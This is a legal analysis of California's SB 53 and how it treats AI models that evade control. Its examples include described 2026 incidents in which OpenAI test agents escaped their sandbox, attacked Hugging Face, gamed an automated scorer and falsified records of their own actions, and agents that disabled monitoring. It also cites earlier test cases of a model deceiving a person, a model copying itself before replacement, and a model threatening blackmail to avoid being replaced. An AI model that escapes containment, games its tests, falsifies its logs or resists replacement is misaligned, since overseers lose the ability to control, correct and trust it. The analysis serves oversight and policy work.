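### What counts as evading control

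"Control" could mean the power to direct a model or the power to restrain it, by limiting what it can reach or by switching it off. The second meaning fits the rest of the act better. Elsewhere, AGORA's copy refers to a model that acts to "subvert the controls or monitoring" of its developer, and to one "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Both phrases describe getting past a restraint. "Evading" also suggests avoiding something through skill or trickery, which is more than failing to comply.

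The legislative record makes a similar distinction. In its September 2025 analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection began its discussion of loss of control with a system that learned to play a boat-racing game and scored points by driving in circles instead of finishing the race. The system did something its designers did not want, but it did not avoid any attempt to stop it. The committee then turned to behaviour "beyond malfunctions", meaning AI systems that had shown a rudimentary ability to evade human oversight.

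An agent that keeps deleting files after a user tells it to stop has malfunctioned if it misread the message. It has evaded the user's control if it blocked the stop command or claimed to have stopped while it continued. A plain refusal should not count as evasion, even though the model is ignoring an instruction. Otherwise, the act would treat a safeguard, such as declining to help someone make a nerve agent, as dangerous conduct.

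A model that breaks out of a test environment is a much clearer case, as long as there was a barrier to get past. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, the test machines were online by mistake, so the models reached real organisations through an open connection. A developer could argue that the models evaded nothing. The counterargument is that the instructions described a closed simulation and that one model continued after recognising in its reasoning that its target was real, though that looks more like ignoring a limit than evading control.

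Whether a model has evaded control also depends on what it was permitted to do. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a test in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to escape from a closed system and send a message. The model did so, then reached the wider internet. Because the researcher had asked for the escape, only the later step looks like evasion.

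If a model copies its weights to a server that the developer cannot reach, the developer can no longer switch off every copy. This clearly counts as evasion, even if a user asked for the copy, because the clause covers evading the control of either the developer or the user. It is less clear whether copying weights within the developer's own network counts, since staff can delete the copy once they notice it.

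Copying a model's weights does not in itself injure anyone, but it might cause a large property loss. The act does not require the property to belong to someone other than the developer. If a model published its own weights, the developer could lose a trade secret worth more than $1 billion, provided a court accepted that copying can damage a trade secret.

When a user strips out a model's safeguards, the user has evaded the developer's control, but the model is doing what the user wants. In the act, "evading" describes an action by the model, though one could argue that a model running outside its developer's rules is outside the developer's control, however it got there. Even if this clause doesn't apply, the risk may qualify under the weapons clause or the clause on unsupervised attacks. If the altered model later resisted the person who altered it, it would be evading that user's control.

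### The link between evasion and harm

Evasion creates a catastrophic risk only if the resulting incident could exceed the harm threshold. Suppose an agent runs the cooling system at a chemical plant and blocks the operators' attempts to shut it down, and an explosion then seriously injures 60 workers. The risk of such an explosion can meet the definition because the agent evaded its user's control, even though the agent has not helped with a weapon and its conduct may not amount to murder, assault or a cyberattack.

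The clause therefore partly makes up for the crimes missing from the act's list, such as arson and manslaughter. But if the agent had miscalculated the cooling and nobody had tried to intervene, the same 60 injuries would probably fall outside the definition.

The harm must arise from an incident "involving" the evasion, which seems looser than requiring the evasion to cause the harm. If an agent escaped its test environment and then crashed a payment network by mistake, the escape would be part of the incident even though the mistake caused the damage.

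### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The act defines a "critical safety incident" separately from catastrophic risk. A frontier developer must report such an incident to the Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days of discovering it.

| Event | What else the act requires |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights | Death or bodily injury |
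| A catastrophic risk that materialises | Resulting harm, probably above the 50-person or $1 billion threshold |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | No injury, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

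SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control" either, and the term seems broader than evading control, since staff could lose control of a malfunctioning agent that had done nothing to evade them. A developer has to report a loss of control only if it injures someone. One person's broken arm is enough, but if an escaped model destroyed $900 million of data and hurt nobody, the developer would not have to report the loss of control.

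The entry on catastrophic risks can be read in two ways, because the act gives no minimum size for the harm at this point. Arnold and Llerena read the provision as requiring harm above the threshold. This is the more natural reading, because a risk of mass harm materialises when mass harm happens. One could also argue that the risk has materialised, and that any harm is reportable, when a model that could have injured 80 people injures 10.

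Only the deception category can apply when nobody has been hurt and there has been no huge property loss. It covers deception of the developer, so deceiving a customer does not trigger it.

According to the committee's September analysis, late changes to the bill narrowed certain categories of reportable incidents to events that result in harm. Arnold and Llerena think this defeats the purpose of reporting, which is to give the government information it does not already have. They would require developers to report model theft and loss of control even when nobody is harmed. New York's and Illinois's laws have the same gap because they define critical safety incidents identically.

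### The evidence when the act passed

The committee had two reasons for taking loss of control seriously. Training that rewards a model for reaching a goal can teach it to reach the goal in ways nobody intended, and the committee warned that such mistakes could be catastrophic once AI has critical roles in society. Several models had also behaved in tests as if they were avoiding oversight:

- GPT-4 tried to hire a person to solve a puzzle that keeps bots off a website, and claimed to be visually impaired when asked whether it was a bot.
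- A model that was due for replacement inserted its own code into the computer meant for its successor.
- Some models that were losing at chess tried to hack the opposing program.
- Claude Opus 4, told that it would soon be replaced, indicated an intent to blackmail the engineer responsible.

Researchers had set up all of these situations, and the committee acknowledged that the behaviour came from research settings. It also reported "considerable disagreement among experts" about rogue or deceptive AI, partly because the evidence was limited, though growing. Legislators therefore faced what the International AI Safety Report calls an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early might prove unnecessary but waiting could leave society unprepared.

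Eight California members of Congress called the concerns behind SB 1047 "hypothetical" in 2024, and some technology executives called them "science fiction", according to Mission Local. That criticism is fair when applied to the tests, because a model that threatens blackmail in a test designed to elicit it may never do so in ordinary use, and none of the examples came close to injuring 50 people.

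### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and placed the models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. According to its technical report, agents got past those restrictions on 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems, ran code on 41 of its servers, reached limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

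An internal research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release, did most of this. The company had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to customers, played a smaller part.

Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July about activity inside its own network, and the company began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July it linked its agents to the breach and informed Hugging Face, and on 21 July it announced its involvement.

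OpenAI invited two staff members from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated through an unauthorised channel and about 700 of them joined the attack. Some recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could get passing scores on tasks they could not solve.

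The investigators also found that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the evaluated transcripts contained successful falsifications, all on a small scale.

This account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. The three investigators spent six days at the company and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they described the agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigation did not cover how the company had responded or whether its planned fixes would work.

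### What the breach added to the evidence

The breach shows that models can evade control even when researchers haven't written a scenario to encourage it. OpenAI wanted the models to hack assigned targets, but nobody asked them to leave the test environment or attack another company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the breach a "warning shot" and acknowledged that agents could now take dangerous actions that no human had directed.

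The episode is weaker evidence for the more dramatic fears. The agents were pursuing a test score, so it resembles the boat race more than the blackmail experiment. The conditions were also unusual, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their shared channel. A persistent model with an impossible task and few safeguards is more likely to misbehave than one answering customers' questions.

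However, the act covers risks from development and internal use, so unusual conditions inside a developer's laboratory still count. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents. Singer and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's November report, that risks once considered hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns".

### Whether the breach showed a catastrophic risk

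Assuming both models exceeded the act's computing threshold, the breach clearly involved conduct listed in the act. The agents got past barriers OpenAI had built to contain them, and for 11 days the company did not know they were on the internet. Evading control can be temporary, just as a prisoner who is recaptured has still escaped. The conduct therefore counts even if OpenAI always had the power to shut the agents down, as it could argue. The attack on Hugging Face also fits the previous clause, because it was an unsupervised cyberattack.

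The risk was probably foreseeable by July. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating and using the internet without permission. On 27 June there was a security alert, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. The company made repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, a day before the agents got out again. OpenAI has acknowledged that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

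The doubtful element is whether the possible harm was large enough to meet the act's threshold. Nobody reported an injury, and the published accounts do not put a dollar figure on the damage. Meeting the threshold would require evidence that the same agents could have caused greater harm.

The breach is much stronger evidence of the conduct than of harm on a catastrophic scale, though it gives some evidence of wider danger. The agents gained administrator-level access at Hugging Face, whose models and data many other businesses use, and one agent drafted a change to the company's private source code. A harmful change could have spread widely if it had reached customers. But this one never reached the live service, and the agents were looking for help with a test, not trying to cause damage.

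### Whether OpenAI had to report it

Only the category for deception of the developer could apply to the breach, because the other three depend on harm. Without an injury, the breach cannot qualify as reportable loss of control or as a reportable compromise of model weights, and the known damage is far too small for a catastrophic risk to have materialised.

In July, Arnold and Llerena were unsure whether the breach met the deception requirement because nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. The evidence of falsified records, published on 26 August, makes the requirement easier to meet. OpenAI could respond that the agents meant to fool an automated scorer, not the people monitoring them. That distinction is reasonable, but the transcripts were also the company's record of what its models had done, and falsifying them undermines monitoring whatever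 the purpose. The small scale of the falsifications weakens this argument.

SB 53's exclusion for certain evaluations probably does not apply to the one OpenAI was running, although KQED reported that the law expressly excludes that kind. The exclusion covers an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and the behaviour is deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI's test measured hacking skill against assigned software.

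The remaining requirement is that the deception occurred "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest to satisfy. The August reports provide some evidence that it was met, because Wijk and colleagues found that agents working together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, and hundreds of agents cooperating on an attack are more dangerous than one. But the act ties the increased risk to the deception, and the cooperation mattered more to the attack than the falsified records did. On the public evidence, the breach probably fell just short of being reportable, though a careful lawyer could argue that it was reportable.

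A later disclosure may fit the category better. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI revealed in October that agents it had deployed internally had been able to suppress alerts from OpenAI's own monitoring and disable that monitoring. The article does not give enough detail to determine whether the incident involved deception or demonstrated a greater risk of mass harm.

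### California's response

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson for the agency later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Snow spoke 16 days before OpenAI and the outside investigators published their reports, so the evidence about falsified records was not yet public. As of December 2026, the agency had not publicly revised his answer.

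There is no public record of OpenAI filing a report with the agency. According to KQED, the company told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but that does not establish that it used the SB 53 process. OpenAI could have filed a report without the public knowing, because the act exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The agency must begin publishing annual summaries in January 2027, but these will be anonymised and aggregated, so they may not show whether OpenAI filed a report.

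Senator Wiener's comments became more critical over the summer. In July he told KQED that SB 53 was "meaningful and impactful" but that the work was not finished. In early September he joined legislators from New York and Illinois in calling for an industry-wide safety pact. They called the agents' behaviour "a warning shot to us all" (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). Wiener also told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach.

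That is plausible but not certain. SB 1047's final text would have required developers to report incidents in which a model autonomously did something its user had not requested, even if no one was injured. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, which raises much the same difficulty as SB 53's deception category.

Other officials disagreed about whether SB 53 was working. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with it. Governor Newsom's office replied to critics that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The Next Web reported that Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for mandatory disclosure of attacks by AI agents, and later in August OpenAI also asked for the law to be strengthened.

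Attorney General Rob Bonta instead opened an investigation and then served a subpoena on OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that the suit alleges public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and quotes Bonta calling the breach "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI company had identified.

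News coverage of the complaint does not mention a claim under SB 53. Unlike SB 53, the nuisance claim has no 50-person or $1 billion threshold, so Bonta can pursue it without proving that the agents could have caused mass harm. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the court agrees, developers will find it harder to argue that similar escapes are unforeseeable under SB 53, although they could still dispute whether the risk is material and whether the harm could be large enough.

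## What the act requires developers to assess and report

The definition of catastrophic risk matters in practice because of the duties that refer to it. Most of these are in section 22757.12 of the Business and Professions Code, and the heaviest fall on large frontier developers. Each of these companies must publish a frontier AI framework covering ten topics, which AGORA's copy of the act lists. Five of them concern the assessment of catastrophic risk most directly:

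- the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and how it assesses them
- the mitigations it applies in response to the results
- its review of both before it deploys a model or uses it "extensively" in-house
- its use of third parties to assess the risks and the mitigations
- its handling of catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight

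The other five topics are outside standards, updates to the framework, security for unreleased model weights, incident response and internal governance.

### How a self-written framework becomes binding

The act requires a developer to describe its own approach to catastrophic risk and then "implement" and "comply with" what it has written. It does not prescribe any test, such as an uplift trial or a simulated cyberattack, or require a developer to hold back a model that reaches a certain score.

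Suppose a company commits in its framework to running an uplift trial on chemical weapons before every release. If it skips one, it violates the act, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A competitor that promised only "appropriate testing" could probably skip the same trial lawfully. Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

Under SB 53, a developer can find a serious catastrophic risk, publish a summary of it and still release the model, unless its own framework prohibits the release. SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk, according to the September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

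Anthropic supported this approach in a letter that the committee quoted. The company preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, and argued that without a law, developers would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. Leaving tests out of a statute is also practical, because a test that challenges this year's models may be trivial for next year's.

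The act gives developers a reason to make vague promises, since a precise promise is easier to break. It also makes developers hard to compare, although the Legislature called for "standardized, and objective reporting" in its findings.

Developers can rewrite their frameworks. They must review them at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. A company might therefore drop a commitment on 1 March, release a model without the promised test on 10 March and publish the change on 31 March. It could argue that it complied with the framework in force on the day of the release. The better reading is that the old commitment still applied, because the act requires a developer to comply with and publish the same framework.

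The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the Hugging Face attack, alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The complaint's caption does not cite SB 53, but if any of those policies was part of OpenAI's frontier AI framework, the failure would also violate the act.

On 18 November 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations from the experts he had convened in September. The experts proposed that the state, not companies, set baseline standards and that developers undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These changes would replace SB 53's indirect duty with a direct one.

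The experts also suggested that state officials might assign evaluations to auditors, so that companies would no longer choose who evaluates them. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR employee who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The recommendations have no legal force unless the Legislature acts on them.

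### Whether a framework can omit a kind of listed conduct

The act expressly requires developers to address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. A framework that sets detailed thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks but never mentions models that evade control would therefore almost certainly be incomplete. The Assembly committee also expected developers to explain whether the risks they assess arise from misuse or from model evasion.

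It is less clear whether a framework may omit theft, extortion, assault and murder by an unsupervised model, since the list of ten topics does not mention crimes. The developer could argue that it need only describe the thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", and that it uses none for these crimes. The committee's synopsis supports this argument because it describes the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they assess catastrophic risks, and "whether" suggests that a developer may answer no.

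The opposing argument starts from the act's definition of a frontier AI framework as a set of protocols "to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". The act defines those risks to include all the listed conduct. If a developer could leave out one kind of conduct without explanation, it could also leave out the other two, and its framework would then cover no catastrophic risk.

A framework that never mentions crimes a model might commit without supervision probably does not comply. A developer has a much better case if it explains why its models cannot yet steal on a large scale without supervision, what evidence it relies on and when it will reassess, because that describes how it approaches the risk. If the developer's own tests contradicted this explanation, it could violate the act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

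The act requires thresholds for capabilities, so a developer does not need a separate threshold for each crime. A single capability, such as operating computers for days without help, might enable theft, extortion and a cyberattack. One threshold for that capability could cover all three if the developer makes the connection clear.

### Internal use and the meaning of "any assessment"

Large frontier developers must send the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use". Summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The act does not require the agency to approve the schedule.

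The act does not define "internal use". Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) suggests that the phrase may refer to updates or modifications to a model. It more naturally refers to the developer's own use of a model, such as having it write the company's software. The list of framework topics supports this reading because it contrasts deploying a model with using it extensively in-house.

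Testing is harder to classify. An engineer who runs a model in a hacking test is using it inside the company, but the definition of catastrophic risk lists "development" and "use" separately, so a developer could argue that testing is only development. The committee's explanation supports including testing. It wanted these summaries because the most serious risks may emerge well before deployment, and it quoted the Governor's first expert group on the need to oversee "internal testing". Leaving out the riskiest tests would defeat much of that purpose.

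It is also unclear whether the duty to summarise "any assessment" requires a developer to carry one out. Two guides for companies are written as if it does. The National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) states that large developers must report a risk assessment every three months, and Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* describes a quarterly summary "assessing catastrophic risks".

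The text of this provision alone does not support reading a duty to report assessments as a duty to conduct them. The act also requires developers to report "any critical safety incident", which does not imply a duty to have one. The Legislature could have drawn an explicit duty from SB 1047, which would have required developers to assess before deployment whether a model could cause critical harm.

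However, the rest of the section makes it difficult for a large developer to avoid assessments altogether. The developer must describe in its framework how it approaches "assessing and managing" the risk from internal use, and must then follow that approach. It must also explain how it applies mitigations "based on the results of assessments", which presupposes that it carries out assessments. The three-month schedule also suggests that the Legislature expected developers to have something to send.

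The best reading is therefore that a large developer must assess the risk from internal use under the framework, not under the duty to send summaries. So if it commits to one internal assessment a year, it may have nothing to summarise in the other three quarters. A short note to the agency confirming this would be prudent, though the act does not clearly require one.

An earlier version of the bill would have made information about internal risk assessments public. Under the final act, summaries of these assessments are confidential and exempt from the public records law. Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which links to its reporting portal, lists the summaries as one of two kinds of report the agency accepts.

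The act gives Cal OES few duties for handling developers' summaries of internal risk. The agency must review incident reports and publish yearly totals, but it doesn't have to do either for the summaries. The provision that lets it pass incident reports to the Governor, the Legislature and other authorities doesn't mention the summaries, and the act limits access to them to staff with a "specific need to know". The Attorney General alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. It is unclear whether Cal OES could give him a developer's summaries to help with such an investigation.

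The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected to the summaries for the opposite reason. They considered quarterly reports unnecessary and warned that criminals or foreign governments might steal them. The concern is fair because a detailed account of how a model could be dangerous would interest an attacker. But the developer writes the summary and can leave out technical details that officials do not need.

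### One model from internal use to release

Suppose a large frontier developer finishes training a model in February 2027. In its framework, it has committed to testing for all three kinds of conduct the act lists, before extensive internal use and again before release. It has also promised to have an outside laboratory test whether the model can help with weapons.

In March, the company wants 2,000 engineers to use the model. In its tests, the model completes a simulated cyberattack without supervision in 2 of 10 attempts, but gives poor advice on weapons and does not try to evade monitoring. The company restricts the model's internet access, and managers review the results before approving wider use. It publishes nothing because it has not deployed the model, but it sends Cal OES a summary at the end of the month.

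In May, further training on scientific papers makes the model much better at virology. The company had promised to repeat its tests after any large gain in ability, so it repeats them and includes the new results in its June summary.

In July, the outside laboratory gets access to the model, which does not count as deployment. The laboratory finds that the model's safety filters miss some dangerous requests in less common languages, and the company improves the filters.

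In September, the company starts selling access. By then, it must have published a transparency report, which can be part of a longer system card. The report must summarise the risk assessments, their results, the extent of the laboratory's involvement and the other steps the company took to follow its framework. A summary that omitted the gap in the filters and suggested that they had always worked could be misleading.

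The company may redact the laboratory's test questions to protect public safety. It must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A federal contract could also limit what the company publishes, because the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the contract's terms.

A December update might make a company's model much better at hacking. The company must then publish a new report if the model counts as "substantially modified". The company must explain in its framework how it decides this, so it sets its own threshold for further disclosure.

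If the company had never promised outside testing, it could have released the model without any, as long as it made clear in the report that no third party was involved. Because it did make that promise, skipping the laboratory's tests would have violated the act, even if the company had disclosed this in the report.

If the company had kept the model in-house permanently, it would never have had to publish a transparency report. The public would have seen only the general framework, and Cal OES would have received the only required account of the model's risks. OpenAI did not intend to release the model that did most of the hacking in the Hugging Face attack.

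### Who owes each duty

| Duty | Who owes it | What the developer must assess | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk, by the methods the developer has chosen | The public sees the framework, apart from redactions |
| Summarise risk assessments in a transparency report | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk from the model it is deploying | The public, apart from redactions |
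| Send summaries of internal-use assessments | Large frontier developers | Catastrophic risk from its own use of its models | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Publish basic facts in a transparency report | All frontier developers | No risk | The public |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Whether an event fits one of the four categories | Cal OES, which may pass reports to other authorities |
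| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Nothing, though a claim needs a reasonable basis | Anyone who receives the statement |

### What smaller frontier developers owe

A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less does not have to assess catastrophic risk. Its transparency report need only give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. The report does not have to cover dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to carry out cyberattacks.

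The definition still applies to smaller developers, because they must report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised and some kinds of deception that demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". A developer that has never measured the risk will find it hard to tell whether the risk has increased, so a careful small developer may need to do some of the assessment that the act does not require of it.

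The definition also governs what these companies claim about catastrophic risk. Suppose a startup advertises, without testing its model, that the model "could never help anyone build a weapon". If the claim is wrong, the startup can escape liability only if the claim was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances. Such a confident claim would be hard to defend as reasonable without testing. The rule discourages false reassurance but does not encourage disclosure, because a startup that makes no claim about catastrophic risk has nothing to defend.

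Enforcement against smaller developers is weak. The act's penalty provision names only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident or makes a false claim faces no civil penalty under it. The Attorney General might instead use California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful business practices. The developer could argue that the Legislature chose to spare smaller companies from penalties.

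The three business groups argued that the act should focus on "model risk, not developer size". They cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as proof that small developers can build powerful models, and quoted a warning from the Governor's first expert group against thresholds based on a developer's size. In its findings, the Legislature partly conceded the point, acknowledging that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. It reserved the stricter duties for large developers because, according to the committee, they are better able to bear the cost.

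The revenue test also lags because it is based on the previous calendar year. A company with $400 million in revenue in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large frontier developer until January 2028. It could release several powerful models in 2027 without publishing a risk assessment for any of them.

These boundaries may change. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the California Department of Technology invited comments until 1 June 2026 on who should count as a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a company is covered. If the Legislature lowered the revenue threshold, more companies would have to do risk assessments.

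### The wider definition for whistleblowers

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk again in section 1107 of the Labor Code, which protects employees who report dangers. This definition has the same harm threshold and covers the same three kinds of conduct, but it refers to a "foundation model" rather than the main definition's "frontier model", so it sets no minimum amount of computing power.

Suppose a frontier developer also trains a small general-purpose model using 10^24 operations, 1% of the threshold for a frontier model. An employee discovers that the small model can guide someone through making a nerve agent. The act doesn't require the company to address this model in its framework, but it can protect the employee for reporting the danger.

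The risk must still come from a frontier developer, so the section does not protect employees of a company that has built only small models.

The difference may be left over from an earlier draft, since the committee reported that amendments had excluded models below the computing threshold. But the Labor Code chapter has "Foundation Models" in its title and uses the term consistently, so a court would probably apply the chapter as written. It also makes sense to protect warnings about more models than developers must assess, because an employee may be the first to notice that a small model is dangerous.

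The Labor Code also has a slightly wider definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of model weights counts if it results in property loss, whereas the main definition requires death or bodily injury. The wider definition affects which employees are protected, because a "covered employee" is one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of such incidents. A security engineer who guards the weights of a small model could therefore qualify. Developers do not have to report more incidents as a result.

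A covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor or a colleague with power to investigate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's main chapter or that a catastrophic risk from its activities poses a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. The second ground is narrower than the definition of catastrophic risk. A model that might steal $1.2 billion without hurting anyone could meet that definition, but theft alone may not endanger public health or safety.

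All frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights and must not retaliate against them for protected reports. The act requires only large frontier developers to set up an internal reporting system, though the National Law Review says this requirement covers all frontier developers. The system must accept anonymous reports and give the employee who made the report monthly updates on any investigation.

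These protections matter most where the public cannot see an assessment or the developer never made one. An employee who knows that the company skipped a promised test can report the violation without proving that the model is dangerous. However, legislators removed contractors from the bill, and the committee noted that this leaves outside testers and auditors unprotected. In the example of the model released in September, someone at the outside laboratory who reported the gap in the filters could not rely on these protections. According to CalMatters, the Governor's experts recommended extending them to contractors and former employees.

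## How developers have turned the definition into tests

A large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but it chooses its own tests. Developers usually divide the dangers into categories, such as weapons and cyberattacks, and set capability thresholds for each. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these thresholds among the features that twelve companies' policies share.

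A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network, while the act's definition describes a possible incident, including how many people it would hurt and whether the model would contribute materially to it. A test result is therefore rarely enough to determine whether a risk is catastrophic.

### OpenAI's framework

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it treats as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. The document also summarises the company's safety rules under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers the four risks that the EU code directs companies to assess: cyber offense, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI therefore has to fit the conduct listed in SB 53 into the EU code's categories.

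OpenAI's description of the risk stays close to the statute. It refers to "foreseeable and material" risks, to a model that will "materially contribute" to harm and to a single incident. But its casualty figure, "greater than 50 fatalities", leaves out serious injuries, so the 80 hospital patients in the water-utility example would not count toward it. The omission may have no legal effect, because OpenAI presents the figure as one example of "severe harm" and elsewhere adopts the act's definition by reference. It could still lead staff to screen only for deaths.

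In other ways, the description is broader than the act. It has none of the three exclusions and does not limit the risk to the listed conduct. Its cyber category includes models that make attacks easier for malicious people, so it covers human-directed attacks, which the act probably leaves out. Its CBRN category includes accidents.

OpenAI sets three tiers of capability in every category except harmful manipulation, where its approach is still exploratory.

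| Category | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber offense | Gives help equivalent to public resources, or material help with known methods | Removes bottlenecks to larger campaigns, for example by automating a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out a novel attack from a high-level goal |
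| CBRN weapons | Adds little to public information, or gives experts minor help | Enables a person with basic technical training to create a known biological or chemical threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Loss of control | Works below expert level and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted tests | Matches an expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably rule out that it is evading control |

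The weapons and cyber tiers closely follow the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's older voluntary policy. That policy defined severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The new framework lowers those figures to 50 people and $1 billion but keeps nearly the same capability thresholds, so a model might be able to contribute to an attack that injures 60 people well before it reaches Tier 2.

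Tier 2 for weapons compares the model with the tools available in 2021, before chatbots came into wide use. This fits the act well because the public-information exclusion does not count another foundation model as an alternative source, and a fixed 2021 baseline similarly stops a company from including its rivals' latest models in the comparison.

OpenAI's tiers match SB 53's definition less closely for trained users. The weapons clause covers expert-level help to anyone, but the tiers mention help to experts only when it is minor (Tier 1) or leads to a new kind of threat (Tier 3). A model that gave a trained chemist major help with a known nerve agent would not clearly belong in either tier.

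Radiological and nuclear weapons have no tiers of their own. OpenAI explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and that an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment. This explanation is reasonable for nuclear weapons but weaker for a bomb that spreads radioactive material, which requires no secret design.

OpenAI also limits which models its framework covers. The framework applies to models released to outsiders, but it covers in-house models only "in some cases", and only for the risk that a model gets around oversight. The act requires large developers to address catastrophic risk from internal use generally, and names getting around oversight as just one example. Read literally, OpenAI's wording omits the risk that someone inside the company uses an unreleased model to help make a weapon.

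OpenAI goes further than the act requires by promising not to deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds "acceptable" levels. The act makes that promise binding, but a breach would be hard to prove because OpenAI does not define an acceptable level.

### Anthropic's two policies

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a plan for complying with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It released its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the act took effect. Anthropic described three areas of risk: cyber offense, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, it had added harmful manipulation. Like OpenAI, Anthropic sorts model capabilities into tiers.

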